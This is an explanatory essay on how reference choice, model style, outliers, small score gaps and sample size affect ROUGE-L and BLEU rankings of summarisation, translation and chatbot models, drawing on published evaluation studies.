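ROUGE-L measures how closely a text matches particular references, so the choice of references influences which model scores higher. Suppose an article reports that a drug lowers blood pressure in men but not in women, and the reference summary says only "the drug lowers blood pressure". A model that has learned to write in the same style produces the same five words and scores 1. Another model writes "the drug lowers blood pressure in men but not in women", which is more accurate, and scores 0.63.

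A copy of the reference gets the highest possible ROUGE-L score, so if the reference is poor, a model loses points for writing something better.

### The same translations scored twice

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, showed that reference texts affect BLEU scores in machine translation. Human translators often follow the word order and phrasing of the original too closely, producing text known as translationese. A system that writes more naturally than the translators did will therefore share fewer words with their references.

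The researchers compared three English-to-German systems on 1,997 sentences. One had learned only from existing translations. The other two also used ordinary German text, one to correct the output afterwards (automatic post-editing) and the other to create extra training examples (back-translation). Linguists then paraphrased the references as heavily as possible without changing the meaning, and the researchers rescored the same translations against the paraphrases.

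| | Translations only | Post-editing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0 to 100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard references | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With the standard references, the system that people rated lowest came first. Using the paraphrased references put the systems in the same order as the human ratings, but adjacent systems were only 0.2 points apart.

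The change in matching phrases helps to explain the result. For the top system in that year's translation contest, the four-token sequence that most often matched the standard references was the German for ", he said.", which matched 28 times. With the paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were names and facts, such as the magnitude of an earthquake.

Raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the references they came from (81.8 against 85.3), even though the paraphrases were more useful for scoring. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters find a translation harder to check when its structure differs from the original, so the paraphrases may have been better than their ratings.

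### GPT-3 and the news summaries

In 2022 the same problem appeared in summarisation, on a much larger scale. The leading systems had trained on thousands of news articles paired with reference summaries, so they had learned to write like the references. GPT-3 could summarise an article from a one-line instruction, without that training.

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3 with two other models. BRIO is one of these specialised systems, and T0 is a general model whose training had included some of the standard news datasets. For each of 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from 2022, three people saw all three models' summaries and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The paper also reports ROUGE-L on 500 articles from each of several older test sets, including XSum, which consists of BBC articles.

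| System | Voted best, CNN | ROUGE-L, older CNN | Voted best, BBC | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

People ranked GPT-3 first on both news sources, but it had the lowest ROUGE-L score on each. It trailed BRIO by 7 points on CNN and 20 on XSum, and researchers had generally trusted ROUGE differences of five points or more.

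The human study and the ROUGE-L scores used different articles. Goyal and colleagues chose new articles for the human study because GPT-3 might have been trained on the old ones. The table therefore doesn't show people and ROUGE-L disagreeing about the same summaries, but newer articles alone are unlikely to have reversed such large gaps. Length doesn't explain the votes either. GPT-3's summaries were about nine words longer on average, but the correlation between extra length and extra votes was only 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC. People preferred GPT-3 on average, but all three judges agreed on it for fewer than 30% of the articles.

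A fourth test set, Newsroom, gives the best evidence that ROUGE-L was rewarding imitation. T0 beat GPT-3 by 4, 6 and 15 points on the other three sets, all of which T0 had trained on. On Newsroom, which T0 had not trained on, GPT-3 scored slightly higher, 22.2 to 21.4. PEGASUS, which had trained on Newsroom, scored 35.7.

### How bad the references were

XSum's references were easy to collect but poorly suited to the task. Each reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article, and models are given the rest of the article to summarise. The opening sentence often contains a name or detail that the rest doesn't repeat, so a model can match it only by guessing. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that 76.9% of XSum's references contain at least one word that the article doesn't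 support.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had three crowd workers rate each reference and each model summary for 100 articles from XSum and 100 from CNN/DM, whose references are the bullet points on the CNN and Daily Mail websites. On XSum, the workers judged 37% of the references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries by the best instruction-trained GPT-3 model. On CNN/DM, the figures were 84% and 99%.

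The poor references also made the models' own summaries worse. With five XSum references in the prompt as examples, the faithfulness of the same GPT-3 model's summaries fell from 97% to 77%.

On XSum, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful (Kendall's tau of −0.27). Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers, three per article, to summarise 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words. When they computed ROUGE-L for XSum against the freelancers' summaries, the correlation with faithfulness became much more positive. Since the metric was the same, XSum's original references were at least partly responsible for the negative correlation.

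ROUGE-L did better on CNN/DM, where its tau with human ratings of relevance was 0.72. It still favoured the specialised systems over general language models, but a general model that scored more than 5 points (out of 100) above another usually had better human ratings too.

Newer studies disagree on whether models now write better summaries than people. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated human references and summaries by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a five-point scale, the human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence. The human lead in content grew when the comparison used freshly written human summaries. This is a good reason not to blame the older results on human writers in general. XSum's references were written as opening sentences for articles,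 not as summaries.

Better references don't fully solve the problem. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on GUMSum, which has 48 documents from 12 genres with five carefully written summaries each. Llama 3, with 3 billion parameters, had the highest ROUGE-L at 35.3, compared with 34.5 for Claude 3.5. When three computational linguistics students rated the models' summaries, they named Llama's the worst 20% of the time, more often than any other model's, and Claude's 3% of the time.

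### Which references, and how many

The choice of references can change how models rank, even when all the references are good. Casola and colleagues drew one human summary at random for each document, ranked the models by their scores against those summaries, and repeated this 100 times. They then computed Kendall's tau between the rankings.

| Test set | Models | Average tau for ROUGE-L | Lowest tau |
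|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | 20 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| GUMSum (12 genres) | 4 | 0.35 | −1 |
| DUC2004 (very short news summaries) | 4 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

On SummEval, two random choices of references put about 81% of model pairs in the same order. On GUMSum, the figure was about two thirds, and some choices completely reversed the ranking.

Casola and colleagues suspect that DUC2004 is so stable because its summaries are limited to 75 characters. The size of the gaps between models probably matters too. With all available references, the four models' scores spanned 9 points on DUC2004 but only about 1 point on GUMSum. Changing the references can easily reverse a gap of a few tenths of a point but is unlikely to reverse one of several points.

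Using several references for each instance makes the ranking more stable. With the best-score rule, ROUGE needed five to ten references on SummEval to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging the scores across references worked better than taking the best score, especially when there were many references.

Extra references help less if they are written in the same style. Freitag and colleagues commissioned a second set of standard translations and compared BLEU with human ratings of 22 systems. The correlation with the ratings (Kendall's tau) was 0.72 and 0.76 for the two sets separately and 0.75 for both together. A single set of paraphrases gave 0.79, and adding a second set of paraphrases did not improve the correlation.

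Language models can now write references cheaply. *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write 40 references for each sentence in a translation test. Every metric then agreed better with human ratings, and metrics that count n-grams improved the most. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaced the datasets' references with model-written ones because the originals were poor.

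Synthetic references can bring back the imitation problem. If Claude writes the references, a small model that learned from Claude's answers has the same advantage that BRIO had on XSum. In distillation research, it would be hard to tell whether a higher score came from that advantage or from better answers.

### The strongest case for overlap metrics

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has the best results for word overlap on open-ended answers. It uses 889 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and choose the better answer. Several language models wrote references for these questions, and the paper measures how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the user had chosen.

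The comparison included BLEU, two reward models, and a simple baseline that always chose the longer answer. The reward models are language models trained on human preferences to score answers without a reference. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
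| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which has 27 billion parameters, but its results section gives 77.6%. BLEU, a formula from 2002, is therefore either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. Either way, BLEU comes close to the reward model when it has good references.

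BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time with just one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. With a single Claude reference, ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU, so the result isn't specific to BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the two make partly different mistakes.

The quality of the references mattered more than their number. Using Claude or GPT-4o instead of the tiny Qwen model to write the references raised agreement by more than 11 points, while going from one strong reference to five added about two points. The effect of adding references is hard to isolate because Chang and colleagues used different models at each step. The two-reference version used Gemini and DeepSeek, and Claude, one of the best single models for writing references, was not added until the four-reference version.

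The researchers then trained models with BLEU as the reward. This is a harder test, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.3 on four instruction-following benchmarks before training, 44.6 after training with BLEU and 45.9 after training with the smaller reward model. An LLM judge graded all four benchmarks. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These percentages include ties, which favours the BLEU-trained model, but it had clearly not learned to write nonsense.

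The choice of references also affected the results of BLEU training. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 training examples, BLEU training with the training set's own references, about half of them human-written, raised the same benchmark average to 45.3. Training with references from Gemini gave only 34.6, almost exactly the model's score before training. A mixture of five references for each example gave 44.2, slightly less than the best single set.

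### Why length differences and mathematics cause trouble

Gemini is a strong model, but its references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference writers, BLEU tended to agree less with users when this difference in length was larger (correlation −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that unmatched n-grams accumulate as texts get longer and obscure the informative matches.

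BLEU's brevity penalty probably adds to the problem. Suppose two answers have 100 and 120 words and the same share of matching n-grams. Against a 160-word reference, the penalty multiplies their scores by 0.55 and 0.72. Against a 450-word reference, it multiplies them by 0.03 and 0.06, so the longer answer scores about twice as high only because it has 20 more words. Using several references of different lengths reduces this effect, because BLEU calculates the penalty from the reference closest in length to the answer.

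ROUGE-L has no brevity penalty, but it still limits the scores of answers that are much shorter than the reference. A 100-word answer can match at most 100 words of the reference, so its F-score cannot exceed 0.77 against a 160-word reference or 0.36 against a 450-word one. If the reference is much shorter than the answers, the shorter answer has the advantage, as when SILMA-9B answered only "Paris".

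Chang and colleagues also scored 18,219 comparisons with Claude's references and sorted them by subject. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They attribute the poor results mainly to the many ways of writing the same mathematics, and partly to how their program splits equations into tokens.

ROUGE-L can score a wrong answer higher than a correct one that is worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "half of 18 is 9", the wrong answer "half of 18 is 8" scores 0.8, while the correct answer "18 / 2 = 9" scores 0.5 in a program that discards punctuation. In a long solution, the final number affects the score even less, although it may be the only part the user needs.

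### How far this answers the ELI5 criticism

Copying the question scored higher than real systems on ELI5, yet on Chatbot Arena word overlap nearly matched a reward model. Both results can be true because the two tests used very different references and compared very different answers.

ELI5's Reddit replies vary widely in content and style, whereas the references in *BLEUBERI* came from chatbots and were used to judge other chatbots, which tend to organise their answers in similar ways. The references were also probably better than most of the answers they were used to judge, since the best reference writers are models from 2024 and 2025 and the Chatbot Arena data date from 2023. Similarity to a much better answer is a reasonable sign of quality, but when the reference came from the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, BLEU did worse than choosing the longer answer. A new model that is better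 than the reference writer is likely to run into the same trouble that GPT-3 had in 2022.

Chatbot Arena users never saw the references, which makes the 74.2% more impressive than some other good results for overlap metrics. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, ROUGE correlated at 0.68 with human grades on 45 solutions. But the graders used the same reference solution as the metric, so some agreement was to be expected.

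The comparisons in *BLEUBERI* were also easier than a random selection would have been. Chang and colleagues left out every pair that users had called a tie, which removed the closest comparisons. They also left out every pair in which the question or either answer was shorter than 10 words or longer than 512 tokens, which removed the one-word answers that had caused so much trouble elsewhere. The agreement test did not include worthless answers, such as a repeated question, although the training experiment partly fills this gap.

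Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from ranking two models of similar quality. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 52% of questions, and a metric gives the preferred answer the higher score on 74.2% of questions. If the metric is equally accurate whichever model's answer people prefer, it scores A higher on about 51% of questions, and with enough questions it will rank A first. But suppose the metric is slightly biased towards B's style, and is right on 72% of the questions where people prefer A and 76.5% of those where they prefer B. Its overall accuracy is still 74.2%, but it now scores A higher on only 48.7% of questions and ranks B first.

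## From single scores to a ranking of models

A metric can score many single answers wrongly and still rank models correctly. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) compared ROUGE-L with human verdicts on MS MARCO, where systems answer questions from a few paragraphs of text. For one system, ROUGE-L's correlation with human verdicts on single answers was only 0.31, but the systems' average ROUGE-L scores tracked their average human scores well.

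The researchers sorted 1,455 different answers by human verdict and by ROUGE-L score:

| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People judged it correct | 285 | 815 |
| People judged it wrong | 19 | 336 |

A high score was good evidence that an answer was correct, but a low score was poor evidence that it was wrong. Of the answers that scored above 0.5, 94% were correct, as were 71% of those that scored below 0.5. One of the 19 wrong answers with a high score matched an incorrect reference word for word.

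Mistakes like these barely change a ranking if they affect every system equally. Suppose two systems each phrase half of their correct answers differently from the reference. Both averages drop by about the same amount, and the better system still ranks higher.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A model's score on one answer has four parts:

score = quality + shared error + model error + chance error

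Quality here means the score that a perfect metric would give on the same scale. Shared error is the same for all models, such as when a poor reference lowers every score by 10 points, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. Chance error varies from answer to answer without favouring any model, so it averages out over many questions. For example, one model may happen to use the same synonym as the reference on one question, and another may do so on the next.

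Model error is the part of a score's error that comes from a model's habits, such as writing briefly, repeating the question or using the same phrases as the references. It shifts the scores of the model's answers in the same direction, so averaging them does not remove it.

Suppose model A is better than model B by 2 points, but B's style earns it 3 extra points:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
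| Quality | 42 | 40 |
| Shared error | −15 | −15 |
| Model error | 0 | +3 |
| Average score, apart from chance | 27 | 28 |

The researcher sees only the bottom row and picks B. A bigger test would only make this wrong ranking more certain. Suppose chance error makes the gap between the two models vary by about 20 points from question to question. The average gap over 100 questions then varies by about 2 points, and A comes out ahead by luck in 31% of such tests. Over 10,000 questions, the average varies by only 0.2 points, and A almost never comes out ahead.

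If B had no style advantage, the same increase would raise A's chance of winning from 84% to nearly 100%. If A were better by 10 points instead of 2, it would lead by 7 despite B's style. The ranking therefore depends on how large the model error is compared with the difference in quality. A model error of three points is not extreme. BRIO beat GPT-3 by 7 and 20 points of ROUGE-L on older news articles, although people preferred GPT-3's summaries of newer ones.

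Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how many of a metric's mistakes would remain with an unlimited test set. They checked whether the metric and the human raters put the same system ahead in every pair, and repeated this on thousands of random redraws of the data. On SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, they compared 17 systems, or 136 pairs. ROUGE-4, which counts runs of four words, ordered 29.6% of the pairs differently from the raters. With unlimited summaries, it would still order 29.4% wrongly. For BLEU in machine translation, the figures were 14.1% and 12.7%.

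These estimates assume that human ratings contain only chance error, which favours the raters. But chance error alone is a serious problem. In translation, Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a difference of one point on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 judgements, even from a perfectly consistent annotator. BERTScore, whose chance error is small, ordered pairs of translation systems about as accurately as a human evaluation with 600 judgements per system. A slightly biased metric can therefore be a better guide than a small human study. However, ROUGE was much more biased on SummEval than BERTScore was in translation.

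### How one bad system can make a metric look good

Large differences in quality are easy to detect, so a test of a metric is easy if it includes a very bad system. For the invented models A, B and C from the discussion of Kendall's tau, the Pearson correlation of 0.85 was high only because C was much worse than the other two and ROUGE-L scored it much lower. Without C, only A and B remain, and ROUGE-L ranks them in the wrong order.

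Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for this effect in the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation, where human raters had scored the competing systems. They treated a system as an outlier if its human score was too far from the median:

distance = (score − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

They removed systems whose distance was above 2.5 or below −2.5. Unlike the mean and standard deviation, the median hardly moves when one system is terrible, so an outlier cannot hide itself by stretching the scale. The correlations with human scores changed as follows:

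| Translation | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2 compares a translation with the original sentence instead of a reference translation. Its correlation for English to German was 0.92 across 22 systems, but removing two of them eliminated the correlation. A reader who saw only the 0.92 would have trusted YiSi-2 to choose between the other 20 systems, which it could not do.

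Outliers can also make a metric look worse. In Gujarati to English, most metrics scored one poor system too high, so their correlations rose when the researchers removed that system. But scoring a poor system too high is a real mistake, and a study that reports only the correlation without outliers would hide it.

Correlations are also unstable when there are few systems. In German-to-English translation, BLEU had a perfect correlation with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth but a correlation of −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues found similar swings among weaker systems of nearly equal quality. They concluded that there was too little data to tell whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve, as earlier work had suggested.

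They then compared the systems two at a time, 1,362 pairs in all. Papers typically reported improvements of 1 to 2 BLEU points, but differences of that size matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Even when the difference was 3 to 5 points, raters saw no clear difference in about a quarter of the pairs.

Checking BLEU against other metrics offers limited reassurance. When any one of five metrics made a mistake, the other four made it too more than half the time. If the metrics had erred independently and each had been wrong on 20% of pairs, all five would have been wrong together on only about one pair in 3,000. Some of the shared mistakes may have been errors by the human raters, but the metrics also depend on the same references, so a model whose style happens to suit those references is likely to score higher on several metrics at once.

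### Systems that write in different ways

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, tested metrics on 25 leading summarisation systems of the time. Eleven were extractive (they copied sentences from the article) and 14 were abstractive (they wrote new ones). For 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, the researchers split each reference summary into short facts, and crowd workers checked which of these facts each system's summary contained. This collection of judgements is called REALSumm.

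The researchers ranked the systems by human score and calculated each metric's correlation with those scores for smaller and smaller groups of the best systems. When they mixed extractive and abstractive systems, every metric's correlation fell as the group shrank, and some became negative. With only abstractive systems, ROUGE-2's correlation stayed high at every group size. With only extractive systems, the correlations of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L rose as the group shrank.

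Model error would explain this pattern. A system that copies sentences and one that rewrites them will share different numbers of words with a reference, even if their summaries contain the same facts. Most systems within one family have a similar advantage or handicap, so it largely cancels when they are compared with each other. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the researchers did no significance tests because they had so few systems. Correlations within such small groups could also be unstable, as they were for overlapping sets of translation systems, which produced correlations of 1 and −1.

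The study also found that MoverScore, a metric that compares words by meaning, did well on single summaries but badly on systems. Among extractive systems, its correlation with human scores was 0.74 across different summaries of the same article, but only 0.05 across the systems' averages.

Averaging probably caused this drop because it evens out chance differences in quality as well as in the score. On one article, a system may pick the key sentence while another misses it, a difference big enough for a metric to detect. Over 100 articles, each system picks some key sentences and misses others, so the averages end up close together and a small model error can decide the order.

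### What a full test set fixes

In a typical summarisation test set, people can realistically judge only a small part of the summaries, but a program can score all of them. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) pointed out that researchers still tested metrics only on the summaries people had judged. They measured what would change if the metric's scores were averaged over the full test set.

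The data came from SummEval, which covers 16 systems, and REALSumm, which covers 25. Each has human judgements for 100 of the 11,490 articles in the CNN and Daily Mail test set. The metrics were ROUGE, BERTScore and QAEval, which generates questions from the reference and checks whether the summary answers them.

To see how much a ranking depends on the choice of articles, they drew two random sets of the same size, ranked the systems on each and calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. They repeated this 1,000 times for each size. With 100 articles, tau was typically between 0.6 and 0.8, which means the two rankings agreed on 80% to 90% of the pairs of systems. With 11,490 articles, tau was close to 1, and the variance of the system scores (the square of their typical chance error) was about 99% lower than with 100 articles.

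The human rankings were less stable. People had judged only 100 articles, so tau between two human rankings reached at most about 0.8 to 0.85. Any comparison of the metric with human judgments therefore still included chance error from the human rankings.

More stable metric scores also made estimates of how well a metric matches human judgement more precise. When metric and human scores both came from the judged articles, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2's correlation on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84. This range of plausible values for the true correlation was so wide that ROUGE-2 could have been useless or very good. Using metric scores from the full test set narrowed such intervals by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm.

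These reductions apply to a fixed set of systems. Estimating how a metric will do on other systems also requires allowing for the choice of systems, and scoring more articles cannot make up for having few systems. When Deutsch and colleagues resampled both systems and articles, the intervals narrowed by only 14% on SummEval and 12% on REALSumm.

A tau of nearly 1 between two ROUGE rankings means that ROUGE would rank the models in the same order on new articles of the same kind. It does not remove model error, because people might still prefer a different order.

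### What happens when two systems score almost the same

In the other half of the study, Deutsch and colleagues examined how often ROUGE ranks two systems correctly when their scores are as close as those reported in papers. They collected 23 summarisation papers from 2020 and 2021 and noted the difference in ROUGE-1 between the two best systems in each. The differences ranged from 0.12 to 1.28 points out of 100, with an average of 0.49. By contrast, the systems in SummEval and REALSumm differed widely in quality, and many pairs were several points apart.

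They therefore recalculated the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human judgement using only pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart:

| | All pairs | Pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.0 |

The correlations here are values of Kendall's tau, which is calculated from how many pairs of models a metric puts in the same order as people do. On SummEval, ROUGE-1 agreed with people on about 72% of all pairs, but on only 54% of the pairs with close scores. On REALSumm, its agreement fell from about 86% to 50%, which is no better than chance. The correlation was nearly perfect for pairs with large gaps in score, so most of the overall correlation came from these easy pairs.

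BERTScore had the same problem to a lesser degree. On SummEval, its tau was 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the closest fifth.

There is little evidence on close pairs. The 16 systems in SummEval make 120 pairs, and only about 24 of these pairs differ by less than 0.5 points. For 24 pairs, a tau of 0.08 corresponds to 13 agreements and 11 disagreements. Even if the pairs were independent, this result would be consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%, and they are not independent because the same system appears in several pairs.

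Deutsch and colleagues add that there may be too few human judgements to tell similar systems apart, which would make the metric look worse than it is. Suppose ROUGE-1 orders 70% of close pairs correctly and the human scores order 80% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree on only 62% of the pairs. The researchers call their correlations the best estimates available and say definite conclusions are difficult.

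The exact figures also come from ROUGE-1 and from systems that are now more than five years old. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L behaved much the same in the study's additional results, with low or negative correlations for close pairs. It is unknown whether a half-point gap means more or less for today's models, but there is no obvious reason it should mean more.

Deutsch and colleagues still expect a long series of improvements in ROUGE to bring better systems on average, even if many of the individual steps are not real improvements, because ROUGE agrees with human judgments more often than not across all pairs of systems. This argument is weaker when developers aim at the metric itself. Chaganty and colleagues cite a history of the DUC contests in which systems came to match human summaries on ROUGE but hardly improved in human evaluations, so the developers had in effect increased the model error.

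Large score gaps are a safer basis for ranking models than small ones. But the near-perfect agreement on large gaps was found with systems built for the same news summarisation task, and it may not hold for a model trained differently, such as GPT-3.

### Tests on newer models

RECOM, a test with 11,528 questions from AskReddit, is large enough that chance error hardly matters. The standard error of each model's ROUGE-L score is at most about 0.14 points, while the best and worst models are 5.1 points apart. ROUGE-L also separates real answers from randomly paired ones. Even so, the ranking depends on the overlap metric and on how the program combines the scores for different references.

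Falcon3 leads on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, but Qwen2.5 leads on BLEU-4 by 3.78 to 3.73, a gap small enough to be chance. The choice of scoring rule has a much bigger effect. Krishnappa and colleagues normally kept the score for the human reply that best matched a model's answer, but they also calculated the average over all replies. For ROUGE-1, the results were:

| Model | Best-matching reply | Average over replies |
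|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 25.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.4 | 8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.3 | 8.3 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 22.2 | 8.1 |

The two models with the shortest answers rank highest on the best match and lowest on the average. A short answer can match one short reply very closely, while a longer answer probably shares a few words with many replies. ROUGE-L changes in the same way, with Qwen2.5 leading Mistral by 21.1 to 18.1 on the best match but trailing it by 5.6 to 6.4 on the average. Both rankings would be much the same with another 11,528 questions, but neither is evidence of which model people would prefer.

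Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had experts rate six leading models on business questions, such as how to plan a difficult decision in a particular European market. For 32 of the questions, they also had expert-written answers to use as references. They calculated ROUGE-Lsum, the sentence-by-sentence version of ROUGE-L:

| Model | Expert rating (1 to 5) | ROUGE-Lsum |
|---|---|---|
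| Fable 5 | 4.15 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.78 | 0.41 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.68 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.57 | 0.41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.30 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Large | 3.10 | 0.36 |

Arnal and colleagues concluded that metrics of this kind are not useful for determining what leading models can do on such tasks, but their table supports a milder conclusion. ROUGE-Lsum puts ten of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as the experts, reverses one and leaves four tied after rounding. It ranks the weakest model last and the strongest joint first. But it gives GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 the same score, although the experts rated them almost half a point apart. With only 32 questions, chance may also have affected the order of models with similar scores.

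A small translation test gave a similar result. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares three models on Fongbe, a West African language. People gave Gemini 2.20, GPT-4o 1.05 and Claude 1.03, while the BLEU scores, in the same order, were 7.18, 1.87 and 4.97. Gemini came first on both measures, but Claude's BLEU score was more than twice GPT-4o's, even though people rated the two almost equally. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation for these figures, which cannot be right, since BLEU reverses second and third place.

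The best recent result for ROUGE-L comes from *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models the pilot's side of a real flight and compared their replies with those of the human controller. GPT-5.5 also rated a selection of the replies as an LLM judge. The rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the judge's ratings was about 0.5 across single replies and 0.93 across the nine models' averages.

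Controllers use a fixed vocabulary, so there are fewer ways to word a good reply than in ordinary conversation. The models also differed greatly, with the three commercial models well ahead of the six open ones on both measures and Mixtral last on both. A metric that separated the commercial models, the other open models and Mixtral, but ordered the models within each group at random, would average a rank correlation of 0.80. ROUGE-L did better than that, but it put Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, while the judge preferred GPT-5.4.

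In the same experiment, Ghazanfari and colleagues added a transcript of another flight to the prompt. ROUGE-L rose for eight of the nine models, by an average of 1.6 points out of 100, while the judge's overall rating rose by only 0.036 on a five-point scale, which could easily be chance. The models sounded more like controllers but did not give clearly better instructions. The ROUGE-L gain is about five times the gap between the distillation methods AED and AKL.

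There are also reasons to treat the 0.93 with caution. All the replies came from one flight, and the judge saw the controller's real reply, which was also the reference for ROUGE-L. In each test condition, the judge rated only the 25 replies most similar to the controller's, so it did not see the worst ones. A human expert checked 180 of the ratings but could see the judge's scores.

Nine models are also too few to reveal what kind of mistakes lie behind a correlation. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares five LLM judges with human votes on nine systems. A tau of 0.889 means that a judge and the voters agree on 34 of the 36 pairs of systems, and a tau of 0.667 means 30, so four pairs separate an excellent result from a mediocre one. Every judge's tau was within the range expected if its disagreements with the voters were random. The ranking alone therefore could not show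 whether a judge's errors would average out or consistently favoured particular systems.

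## Random error in a small sample

Suppose a researcher draws 100 instances at random from a large test set and runs models A and B on them. A's average ROUGE-L is 2 points higher. With a different random sample of 100, B might have scored higher.

For each instance, take A's score minus B's. The average of these differences is the gap between the two system scores. If s is their standard deviation and n is the number of instances, the standard error of the gap is

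SE = s / √n

The variance (the squared standard deviation) of a sum of n independent differences is n × s². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s² / n. The standard error is the square root of this, s / √n, so halving it takes four times as many instances.

By the central limit theorem, the averages of large samples closely follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. About 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true average. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the observed average difference is a 95% confidence interval. If the researcher repeated the test many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true average difference.

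Suppose s is 0.25, or 25 points on a scale of 100. With 100 instances, the standard error is 2.5 points and the interval is plus or minus 4.9 points. A's lead of 2 points then has an interval from −2.9 to 6.9, so B may well be the higher-scoring model. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points requires (1.96 × 25 / 2)², or about 600, instances. The distillation methods AED and AKL were a third of a point apart. If their scores varied as much, an interval of plus or minus a third of a point would require about 22,000 instances.

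These formulas assume that the test questions are a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar questions. Miller (2024) recommends this view in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because people usually care about a skill, not particular questions. A researcher who scores n of a test set's N instances and only wants to estimate the full-set score can multiply the standard error by √(1 − n/N). For 100 instances out of 500, this reduces the standard error from 4.9 points to 4.4. Scoring all 500 removes the error from choosing instances, but the gap on new questions of the same kind still has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

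### Why both models should answer the same instances

Five invented instances show what happens when both models answer the same questions:

| Instance | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.38 and B's of 0.30, but the differences have one of only 0.25. Both models did well on instance 4 and badly on instance 5, and subtraction removes what they have in common. The general rule is

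Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the models tend to do well on the same instances. If each model's scores have standard deviation σ and the correlation between them is r, this becomes

s = σ × √(2 × (1 − r))

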